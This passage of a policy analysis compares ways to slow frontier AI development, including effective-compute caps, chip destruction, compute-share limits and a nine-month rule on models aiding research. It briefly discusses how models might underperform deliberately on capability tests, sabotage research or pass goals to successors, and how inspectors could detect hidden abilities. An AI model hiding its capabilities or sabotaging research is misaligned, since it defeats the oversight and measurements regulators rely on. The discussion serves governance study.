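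Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of AI 2040, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that Forethought's approach is a very reasonable alternative. He still prefers to build chips, because nobody can un-invent an algorithm and new training methods may break existing safety techniques. More compute would also let developers choose a safer method that took ten times as many FLOP. Forethought accepts that software is more likely than hardware to leak to secret projects.

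### Destroying chips if a deal collapses

Plan A would let the stock of chips grow about 100-fold by 2033, so it proposes destroying the chips built under the deal if the deal breaks down. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country could then easily attack the other's data centres, and the owners could destroy their own as they left. Chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep running. Both countries would keep smaller reserves in "cold storage", roughly in proportion to the chips they had before the deal.

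In the running example, the fleet is 243 times its original size in year five. Destroying every chip added since the start would return it to its original size. The fleet could then do only about an eighth of a permitted run in three months, so a sudden jump would no longer be possible.

Forethought doubts that countries would detect a violation and act within days, which may be all the time they have. It worries most that they would choose not to act. A country that destroyed its rival's chips would lose its own in retaliation, so the fear that discourages nuclear attacks would here discourage enforcement. The country would also have to destroy chip factories and much of the new robotic industry to prevent rapid rebuilding. Every substitute that puts more chips to ordinary commercial use increases these losses.

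Kokotajlo replies that the drawback is deliberate, since countries should take this step only to stop something worse. He concedes that they might hesitate if they thought a rival's project was probably safe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how each side could destroy the other's compute but has almost nothing on how the parties would make decisions.

The risk of collapse is high enough for these problems to matter. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites a co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, the chance within five years is about 29%. The AI Futures Project considers chip destruction less important for a purely domestic rule, which it expects to gain about a year at most if China does not slow down too.

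## Capping effective compute instead of raw FLOP

Limits on training FLOP or the stock of chips don't account for better training methods. A cap on effective compute would correct for this by allowing less growth in raw FLOP when methods improve faster.

### The arithmetic of the rule

A training run's effective compute is its raw FLOP, C, times a multiplier, M, which is the run's efficiency gain over the methods of a reference date. Epoch AI used the same measure in a 2023 forecasting model.

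If effective compute may grow by a factor of G each year, next year's largest run may have an effective size of G × M × C. By then methods have improved by a factor of a, so the multiplier is a × M. Dividing the permitted effective size by the new multiplier leaves (G/a) × C of raw FLOP:

permitted yearly growth in raw FLOP = G / a

The table uses G = 4 and starts from a run of 5×10^26 FLOP.

| Yearly efficiency gain (a) | Permitted growth in raw FLOP | Largest run after five years (FLOP) |
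|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2× | 1.6×10^28 |
| 3 | 1.33× | 2.1×10^27 |
| 4 | 1× | 5×10^26 |
| 5 | 0.8× | 1.6×10^26 |

If methods improve fivefold a year, each year's largest run has to be a fifth smaller than the last.

On the old trend, raw compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. Capping effective compute growth at fourfold a year (G = 4) allows about half that pace, measured in orders of magnitude. If methods keep improving threefold a year, the 1.58-fold cap on raw FLOP allows effective compute to grow 4.7-fold, which is not much looser. If methods improve fivefold, it allows 7.9-fold growth, almost double the limit on effective compute.

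Smaller permitted runs also worsen the hardware overhang. If fleets triple and permitted runs shrink by a fifth each year, the overhang ratio in the earlier example reaches about 930 in year five, compared with 30 under the 1.58-fold cap.

### Measuring the multiplier

A regulator could estimate M from a model's loss on a fixed set of text, from small training runs that compare old and new methods, or from a capability index.

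| | Loss on fixed text | Small matched runs | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and optimisers | Yes | Yes, at small scale | Yes |
| Better data | If it helps predict the chosen text | Yes, at small scale | Yes |
| Post-training | No | Very little | Yes |
| Longer reasoning | No | No | Up to the budget the test allows |
| When the result is known | During the run | Before the run | After training |

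To measure effective compute using loss, the regulator would choose a reference recipe, meaning a fixed set of methods and training data, and a test text that no developer trains on. Training models of several sizes with that recipe gives a curve of loss on the test text against training FLOP. If a new model took 10^26 FLOP and the reference recipe would need 3×10^26 to reach the same loss, the new model's multiplier is 3.

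Loss is a poor guide to post-training, which can make a model worse at predicting ordinary text while making it far more useful. Loss also varies little among the largest models. Under the re-fitted Chinchilla formula, tripling the compute of an optimal 5×10^26 FLOP run lowers the loss only from about 1.864 to 1.856. An error of 0.002 would change the multiplier by more than a quarter, and memorising one test document in a thousand would cause an error of about that size. The formula is being extrapolated at this scale, but any loss curve that flattens has the same problem.

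Developers can watch the loss during training, so a rule could require them to stop at the limit. Mid-run readings would have to allow for the quick drop in loss that usually comes near the end of a run, when developers make the parameter updates smaller.

Inspectors can use matched runs to measure the gain in training efficiency before the large run starts. They train small models with last year's recipe and this year's, then compare how much compute each recipe needs to reach the same score. Twenty pairs of runs at 10^22 FLOP per run would take 4×10^23 FLOP, less than 0.1% of the compute for a 5×10^26 FLOP run.

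The comparison can mislead if the gain depends on scale, as it did for Transformers and for some optimisers. Suppose a new recipe has a gain of 2 at 10^20 FLOP that grows by 10% with each tenfold increase in compute. Inspectors testing at 10^22 FLOP would measure a gain of 2.4, but the gain at 10^27 FLOP would be 3.9. With G = 4, they would let raw FLOP grow 1.65-fold instead of the correct 1.03-fold. Tests at several sizes would reveal the trend, but inspectors would still have to extrapolate it over five orders of magnitude.

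Small models also solve hard tasks too rarely to show most of the gain from RL. A developer choosing between two equally good training recipes would have a reason to pick the one whose advantage appears only in large runs.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a yardstick

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models and benchmarks on one scale. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI (2025) points out that combining easy and hard tests makes it possible to compare models whose training compute differs by a factor of 100,000. No single benchmark covers that range.

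Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model of capability c on a benchmark of difficulty d and slope s:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The ARC-AGI puzzles have a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model at 145 should score 48% and a model at 150 should score 72%. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

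The index includes gains that loss would not measure. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1 and R1, which DeepSeek built from the same pretrained model, scores 139.7. Post-training and the longer reasoning it taught added 6.6 points.

To convert points into compute, a regulator has to know how many points a tenfold increase in FLOP adds when methods stay the same. Ho and colleagues showed how to estimate this from model families, using the Llama models. The Llama 3 models all trained on the same text, as Whitfill and colleagues note, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their size. From 8 to 405 billion parameters, compute rises 51-fold and Llama 3.1's score rises by 13.6 points, or 8 points for each tenfold increase in compute. In the Llama 2 family, a tenfold increase from 7 to 70 billion parameters adds 15 points.

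That difference can determine whether permitted runs grow or shrink. The ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Assuming raw compute grew fivefold a year over that period, methods improved about 11-fold a year if each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 8 points, but only 1.7-fold if it adds 15. With G = 4, the permitted run would shrink by almost two-thirds each year in the first case and grow 2.4-fold each year in the second.

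The scores also have wide margins of error. Claude Fable 5, the top model in the September data, scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. At 8 points per tenfold increase in effective compute, an error of 3.2 points is a factor of 2.5. The whole interval is wider than a year's permitted growth at G = 4, which is 4.8 points. The interval for GPT-5.1, which scores almost the same as GPT-5, is only 2.3 points wide. Epoch AI treats its two anchor models as having no uncertainty, so a regulator would get the least precise scores for new models far above them.

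A model's score can change after its release, because Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive. A law would need to freeze one version of the index, then replace it as models approached full marks on its benchmarks. Epoch AI also warns in its *FAQ* that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own field.

A cap based on the index would give developers a reason to seek low benchmark scores. At present, the main worry is that they inflate their scores by publishing the best results or training for the tests, and test questions can also leak into the training data. Under the cap, developers could hold back their best prompts and tools, or train a model to do badly on the tests. Inspectors would need enough access to get the model's best performance themselves.

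The estimated multiplier also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that the recent speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. A multiplier estimated mostly from mathematics and programming could therefore be too high for other work. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single scale with four skills, partly because some tests that are trivial for people are hard for AI models.

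Anthropic's version of the index illustrates how much these choices can affect the result. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of outside notes on the company's documents, describes this version as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores are not directly comparable to the public ones. *Section 2*, from the same notes, places Claude Mythos Preview above the earlier trend on Anthropic's version. The trend line became between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on where the analyst put the break. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that outside estimates put the same model on trend on the public index.

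### How errors add up

If a regulator assumes a yearly efficiency gain of â and the true gain is a, effective compute grows by a factor of G × a/â each year. After five years, it is (a/â)^5 times the intended limit. The table assumes G = 4 and â = 3, so the intended growth over five years is 1,024-fold.

| True yearly gain | Actual effective growth | Multiple of the intended limit | Compared with the schedule |
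|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 135× | 0.13 | 1.5 years behind |
| 3 | 1,024× | 1 | on schedule |
| 4 | 4,300× | 4.2 | 1 year ahead |
| 5 | 13,000× | 13 | 1.8 years ahead |
| 6 | 33,000× | 32 | 2.5 years ahead |

All of these gains are within the range of published estimates. Even an error of 20% a year compounds to a factor of 2.5 over five years, equal to about eight months of permitted growth.

A raw-FLOP cap is just as sensitive as an effective-compute cap to the true rate of algorithmic progress, a, because when raw FLOP grows by a factor of g, effective compute grows by g × a. An effective-compute cap does better only if the regulator keeps revising its estimate of a.

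### Anthropic's fourfold trigger

Anthropic is the main precedent, although it used effective compute to decide when to test models, not as a general limit on training. Anthropic (2023) introduced the measure in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The company would test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for the tests to give warning while a model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous level, so that training could continue safely during testing.

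In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the time between tests to six months, because quarterly testing had left teams too little time to improve their methods. It dropped the sixfold buffer, reasoning that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. A critic quoted in the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that the company promised only to check "routinely" whether a new assessment was due.

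Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) gives the most careful definition of effective compute. A K-fold increase means the model improves on relevant tasks as much as it would if the baseline model were trained with K times the compute. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining on a weighted mix of datasets, such as coding and science, but called the method an open research question. It measured post-training progress by elapsed time because it had no better metric. The policy also allowed something close to a cap. If a model was just below a danger threshold, the responsible officer could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase in effective compute until stronger safeguards were ready.

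The same version estimates that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. This is the product of annual growth factors of 4.2 for raw compute, 2.8 for algorithms and 3 for post-training, the last of which is an informal estimate. If algorithms and post-training together improve 8.4-fold a year, a limit of G = 4 would cut the raw compute allowed for a training run by more than half each year. Starting from 5×10^26 FLOP, the allowance would fall below the compute used to train GPT-4 within five years.

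Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the capability assessment section that had contained the trigger. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable", but the policy sets no fixed multiple for that judgment.

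The list of changes gives no specific reason for dropping the trigger. Anthropic attributes the wider rewrite to the difficulty of acting alone while competitors move ahead, and says that fixed lists of safeguards had proved too rigid. The difficulty of measuring effective compute may have contributed, given Anthropic's earlier caveats, but the company does not say so. Effective compute still appears in a footnote on what would count as doubling the rate of progress. If compute and efficiency each normally triple in a year, the usual annual "effective scaleup" is 9-fold, and doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold scaleup in a year. The threshold itself refers to aggregate capabilities, and Anthropic says this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

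A rough multiplier was tolerable for scheduling tests because an error only moved a test earlier or later. Under a cap, the same error could make a training run illegal, or permit one that the law was meant to forbid.

### Secrets and the reward for efficiency

Matched runs require a developer's code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. Anthropic let METR's staff see its estimates of algorithmic progress but removed them from the published assessment. For an earlier review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied a nonpublic document that included internal monitoring for signs of accelerating research. These reviews show that outsiders can examine such evidence, although Anthropic shared it voluntarily.

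If a regulator collected every company's methods, a leak could make all developers more efficient at once. Inspectors could instead run the tests on the developer's own chips and leave with only the multiplier. They would then have to check that the large run used the recipe they had tested.

A multiplier measured separately for each developer would also weaken the reward for research. If a company doubles its efficiency, its FLOP allowance halves, and the best model it may train is no more capable. The company still saves half the cost of training, about $300 million on the year-three run in the earlier example. Supporters of a cap may accept the weaker reward, because the cap is meant to slow capability growth. But the company would also have a reason to hide the improvement to keep its larger allowance.

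### A yearly discount set in advance

A regulator could avoid both problems by setting one efficiency discount for everyone. With G = 4 and a discount of 3, every developer at the cap could increase raw FLOP 1.33-fold a year, regardless of its own efficiency gains. A company that improved its efficiency 4.5-fold would increase its effective compute sixfold, and one that improved twofold would increase it 2.7-fold. Developers would still benefit from research into efficiency, and none would have to disclose its methods.

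Britain used a similar formula for telephone prices from 1984. British Telecom could raise its regulated prices each year by inflation minus three percentage points. The three points allowed for expected efficiency gains, and the company kept any savings beyond that until the next review.

While the discount stays fixed, however, the rule is just a raw-FLOP cap with a lower growth rate. For instance, the 0.2 OOM proposal is the same as G = 4 with a discount of about 2.5. Stating the discount separately makes the assumption visible and gives the regulator a number to revise, but the cap responds to actual progress only when the regulator revises that number.

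### Adjusting afterwards

Suppose the regulator assumes a gain of 3 and the true gain is 5. The developer starts from 5×10^26 FLOP and a multiplier of 1, and the first year's limit on effective compute is 2×10^27. The regulator therefore allows 6.7×10^26 FLOP, and the resulting model has effective compute of 3.3×10^27.

The regulator can correct the second year's allowance using the measured multiplier of 5. The limit on effective compute that year is 8×10^27 FLOP. If the regulator still expects a further gain of 3, it divides the limit by 15 (5 × 3) and permits 5.3×10^26 FLOP of raw compute. If the true gain is 5 again, the model's effective compute is 1.67 times the limit. Without the correction, it would have been 2.8 times the limit, and 13 times by year five. If the regulator also raised its expected gain to 5, there would be no excess.

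These corrections cannot undo a model that already exists. A regulator could delay its release or deduct the excess from the developer's next run, but the developer could meanwhile use the model for its own research. Developers might also hold back improvements until after a review if they expected good results to reduce their future allowances. Basing the discount on the whole industry's results weakens that incentive, though not by much when only a few companies are at the frontier.

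Frequent corrections could add more error than they remove. If two ECI scores each have an independent error of 3.2 points, the difference between them has an error of about 4.5 points. At 8 points per tenfold increase in compute, that error is a factor of 3.7 for scores one year apart, but only 1.3 per year for scores five years apart. Averaging over a longer period is therefore more precise, but it responds slowly to a sudden improvement. It also doesn't reduce the uncertainty in converting points to compute, so regulators would need matched runs or new model families to check that conversion.

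### Adding inference

Neither loss nor matched runs would capture the gains from longer reasoning or repeated attempts. To include them, the regulator could divide the allowance by a second factor, i, for the yearly gain from inference. The permitted growth in raw FLOP would then be G/(a × i). If developers triple the inference compute behind each answer every year, Ord's exchange rate of 0.7 makes i about 2.2. With G = 4 and a = 3, permitted runs would shrink by about 38% each year. This would be too strict for tasks on which extra inference had stopped helping.

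A capability index could measure the gain directly if the rule fixed the inference budget for each test. In Epoch AI's September data, GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more compute per answer, scored 161.7. At 8 to 15 points per tenfold increase in training compute, the 3-point difference is equivalent to using 1.6 to 2.4 times as much training compute, although the two scores' uncertainty intervals overlap. A low test budget would miss what the model could do for customers willing to pay more, while a high budget would make the developer shrink its training runs to offset capabilities that few customers could afford to use.

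## Limits on compute use, research and capability

A government could also regulate what a training cap doesn't cover. It could restrict how developers divide their chips between uses, which models they use for research, which training methods they use, or how quickly their models become more capable. Each rule would restrict some substitutes for training compute and push developers towards others.

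### Shares of a developer's compute

The AI Futures Project proposes that American companies devote minimum shares of their compute to two uses. In its example, at least 70% would serve outside customers, and at least 25% would go to safety research that the company publishes. That would leave at most 5% for all capability work, including training runs, experiments and AI researchers.

This would cover every substitute that needs many chips inside the company, such as RL rollouts, synthetic data and automated research. In year three of the running example, 5% of the fleet's yearly output is about 3.4×10^27 FLOP. The largest permitted run uses about 60% of that, leaving the rest for all other capability work. Generating ten tokens of training data for each one kept would take 10% of the fleet's FLOP and so break the rule.

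The shares would not limit expert-written data or ideas that need only small tests. They would favour longer reasoning for customers, because that compute counts towards the 70%, and they would encourage developers to buy chips. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, so a 5% share would cut its capability compute about tenfold. Under a fixed share, capability compute would then grow as fast as the fleet. If the fleet tripled every year, capability compute would return to its old level after a little over two years.

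The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety research would also help capabilities, as much as another 5% of compute would. It expects that a constant share would add most of the extra time while capabilities are relatively low. The project would prefer most of that time to come later, when it thinks haste is most dangerous and more capable AI could contribute more to safety research.

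A later proposal from the same group would cap capability research directly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The table compares the earlier minimums with their example of a company's compute before and after a shift away from capability research.

| Use of compute | Before the shift | After the shift | Earlier minimums |
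|---|---|---|---|
| Capability work | 66% | 20% | 5% (remainder) |
| Customers | 19% | 51% | 70% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% | 25% (published safety research) |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% | not separate |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | not separate |

### Customer use that returns as training data

Compute that serves customers can still contribute to capability work. An outside company could generate synthetic data or rollouts with a developer's model, filter them and sell the results back. The developer could also train on customers' conversations. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on customer data. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check that companies keep both promises.

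The ban on purchases would also stop a developer from buying another company's model outputs for distillation. It would be hard to apply to suppliers of expert-written data, because their experts may use chatbots themselves.

Larsen and Dean would allow training on customer data but count the inference that produced it as capability compute. In their illustration, this inference makes up 2 of the 66 percentage points of capability compute before the shift. They suggest publishing figures every two weeks, but a company might decide to train on a conversation months after it took place, and would then have to correct old figures.

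### Why the safety research would be public

Regulators would struggle to separate safety research from capability research, because many projects involve both. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the code and results. A company that used compute reserved for safety research to improve capabilities would then pay for all of that compute but share the benefit with its competitors.

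Companies would avoid using their best code in experiments they had to publish, and the research could become less relevant to frontier models. The proposal is therefore to start with a share of about 5%, allow approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and raise the share if the arrangement works.

A required minimum of compute for safety research does not slow capabilities if that compute is taken from what would have served customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this choice and finds that capability milestones arrive on the same dates. In one case, with most of the safety work done early, the probability of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 51%, though that reduction depends on assumptions about how much safety research achieves. A rule can restrict the substitutes for training only by limiting the share of compute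 used for capabilities.

### The nine-month rule

The AI Futures Project's other proposal would let only models trained at least nine months earlier conduct or assist AI research. It targets the loop in which each new model helps build the next. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a nine-month-old model would be about 10 points behind the newest. At 8 to 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, that gap is equivalent to using 5 to 20 times less compute to train the research model.

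The gap widens when progress speeds up. If the index rose twice as fast, the same delay would leave research models 21 points behind. In the AI Futures Project's modelling, progress under this rule is therefore faster than under the compute shares at low capability levels and slower at high ones. The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or pass its own goals to its successor. Companies would probably release models to the public before using them for research.

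A developer could respond by running more copies of an old model, letting them reason for longer, or building better tools around them. The rule also doesn't limit experiments. It would need to define a model's age, since a developer could keep an old base model and continue its post-training. It would also need to specify whether a new model that grades rollouts or writes training data counts as assisting research. The authors would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, unless these made the rule too easy to exploit.

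Anthropic has adopted a much shorter delay. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November 2026 a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve the next one, and proposed a law setting the wait at 60 to 90 days. At 14 points a year, a two-week delay amounts to about half a point and a 90-day delay to about three and a half. Two weeks may leave time for safety tests, but the wait would barely weaken the models that do research.

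### Restrictions on research and methods

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would limit research as well as training runs, because better algorithms could keep raising capabilities below any FLOP threshold. It would restrict research that advances frontier AI or endangers verification of the agreement, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. The precedents are restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research.

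Its list of approved training methods is meant to keep new techniques out of monitored runs and also to expose banned research, since an unfamiliar method in a run is evidence that somebody has done such research. The list would catch better architectures, optimisers and RL methods, which raw FLOP counts miss. Developers would put more effort into whatever remained legal, probably including prompting and tools for existing models.

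The main objection is that ideas are much harder to monitor than chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that compute suits verification because inspectors can measure it and few companies have much of it. Ideas have neither property. The MIRI draft allows up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, which could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. Runs up to that size need no approval, so monitoring chips would not reveal whether such a run had tested a forbidden technique.

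Scher and colleagues would focus on the researchers instead. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, few enough for interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work to be useful. This is reasonable while people do the research. If AI systems take over, the number of skilled people will matter less, and Scher and colleagues concede that advances in AI would make their proposal less effective. However, automated research needs many chips and can leave transcripts for inspectors to read.

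A group doing research in secret would still need a monitored training run to confirm methods whose advantage appears only at scale. Research restrictions are weakest against data filters, training tasks and other improvements that researchers can test on a small model.

### Limits on capability

A limit on measured capability would cover any substitute whose effects appear in the tests. The SAFE AI Act, a bill from two Democrats and one Republican in the US House of Representatives, would allow such limits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes the bill's discussion draft, under which a federal body called CAISI could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs".

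The quoted wording gives no rate and no method of measurement. Because the wording includes inputs, CAISI could also use the power to impose a training cap or a limit on research compute. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal as well as external use. Otherwise, a developer could use an untested model for research. Most measures would take effect only after 18 months, by which time the index would be 21 points higher if its recent trend continued. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also describes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues expect the emergency powers to apply almost immediately.

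Like a cap based on the index, any capability limit would give developers a reason to want low scores, and a model might also underperform without being trained to. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could probably detect deliberate underperformance by fine-tuning the model on AI research tasks. If a small amount of training produces a sudden jump in its score, the model probably had the ability already. Automated auditors could also search the developer's work for signs that the developer had trained the model to fail. Fine-tuning works best where inspectors have good tasks and can check the answers, so hidden research judgement would be harder to reveal than hidden coding ability.

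OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss. Companies would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but notes that pretraining loss does not depend on RL. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

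At 14 points a year, that difference equals more than a year and a half of progress. A limit on loss would cover gains from better pretraining data and architectures, but it would push developers towards reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Lorica also relays Anthropic's concern that developers could spend the waiting time finding better training methods to use once the limit rose.

### What inspectors would have to tell apart

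All of these rules require inspectors to know what chips are doing, though under a loss or capability limit they need this mainly to make sure every model is tested. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even a delay on using new models requires a full account of a company's compute. Otherwise, auditors could not rule out that a restricted model was running on chips they had not seen.

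Counting chips is the most mature part of verification. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors with access to data centres could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Checking a chip's location remotely would require new chips or an added processor.

One way to restrict chips to inference is to slow the connections between them. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests replacing the connections between server racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes per second, with ones that carry about 100 megabytes per second. At 16 bits per parameter, a full set of parameter changes for Llama 3.1 takes up 810 gigabytes, so sending it would take over two hours instead of two seconds. The slower connections could still easily carry text for customers, but also rollouts and synthetic data for training.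 Other methods are less ready. Reliably erasing saved models from a rack may be impossible with current hardware, and nobody has demonstrated robust versions of the tests that would keep a chip's memory or processor occupied with harmless work.

Inspectors cannot use connection speeds to tell whether chips are serving customers or doing internal research, because a customer's coding agent and an employee's can use the same model in the same way. They would need to know who requested the work and where the output went. The full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log the user, model, data and chip-hours for every job, and record whether the output feeds into training. AI classifiers and people would sort the jobs, and an outside auditor would verify the totals.

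They consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, but think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a capability share measured at 15% could be as high as 21%, and one measured at 5% could be as high as 11%. The tightest limits may therefore be too small to verify.

Inspectors could check the logs by recording the traffic between chips and rerunning some declared jobs to see whether the results match. If they reran a random 1% of jobs, a violation spread over 300 jobs would go undetected about 5% of the time, provided the recordings were complete. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes such a design, with the reruns done on isolated machines to protect secrets. It treats zero-knowledge proofs, which would confirm a claim about a computation without revealing its contents, as a backup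 for when the technology matures.

### Rules that cover each other's gaps

A cap on run size works well with a cap on the capability share. The share cap also restricts rollouts, experiments and automated research, but on its own it would allow larger and larger runs as the fleet grew. In year five of the example, 5% of the fleet could complete a run about six times larger than the training cap permits.

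A share cap also complements the nine-month rule. The AI Futures Project originally recommended choosing one, but *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a post by elifland and romeo (2026), favours using both if that is politically feasible. The share cap slows research immediately and limits how many copies of an old model a developer can run. The nine-month delay has more effect later, when each new model would otherwise speed up work on its successor.

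A limit on pretraining loss would need a separate limit on post-training compute, including the compute used for rollouts. Together, the two limits would cover better pretraining methods and most of the gain from RL, but not the gain from letting models reason longer when customers use them. An approved list of methods works best alongside a training cap, because the cap keeps banned methods out of the large runs where some of them would help most.

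Capability tests can support any of these rules. The AI Futures Project would use them to adjust the compute shares. A model that hid its abilities could therefore delay a correction, but the existing limit on research compute would still apply. Tests with large inference budgets would also reveal gains from longer reasoning, which none of the other pairs restricts.
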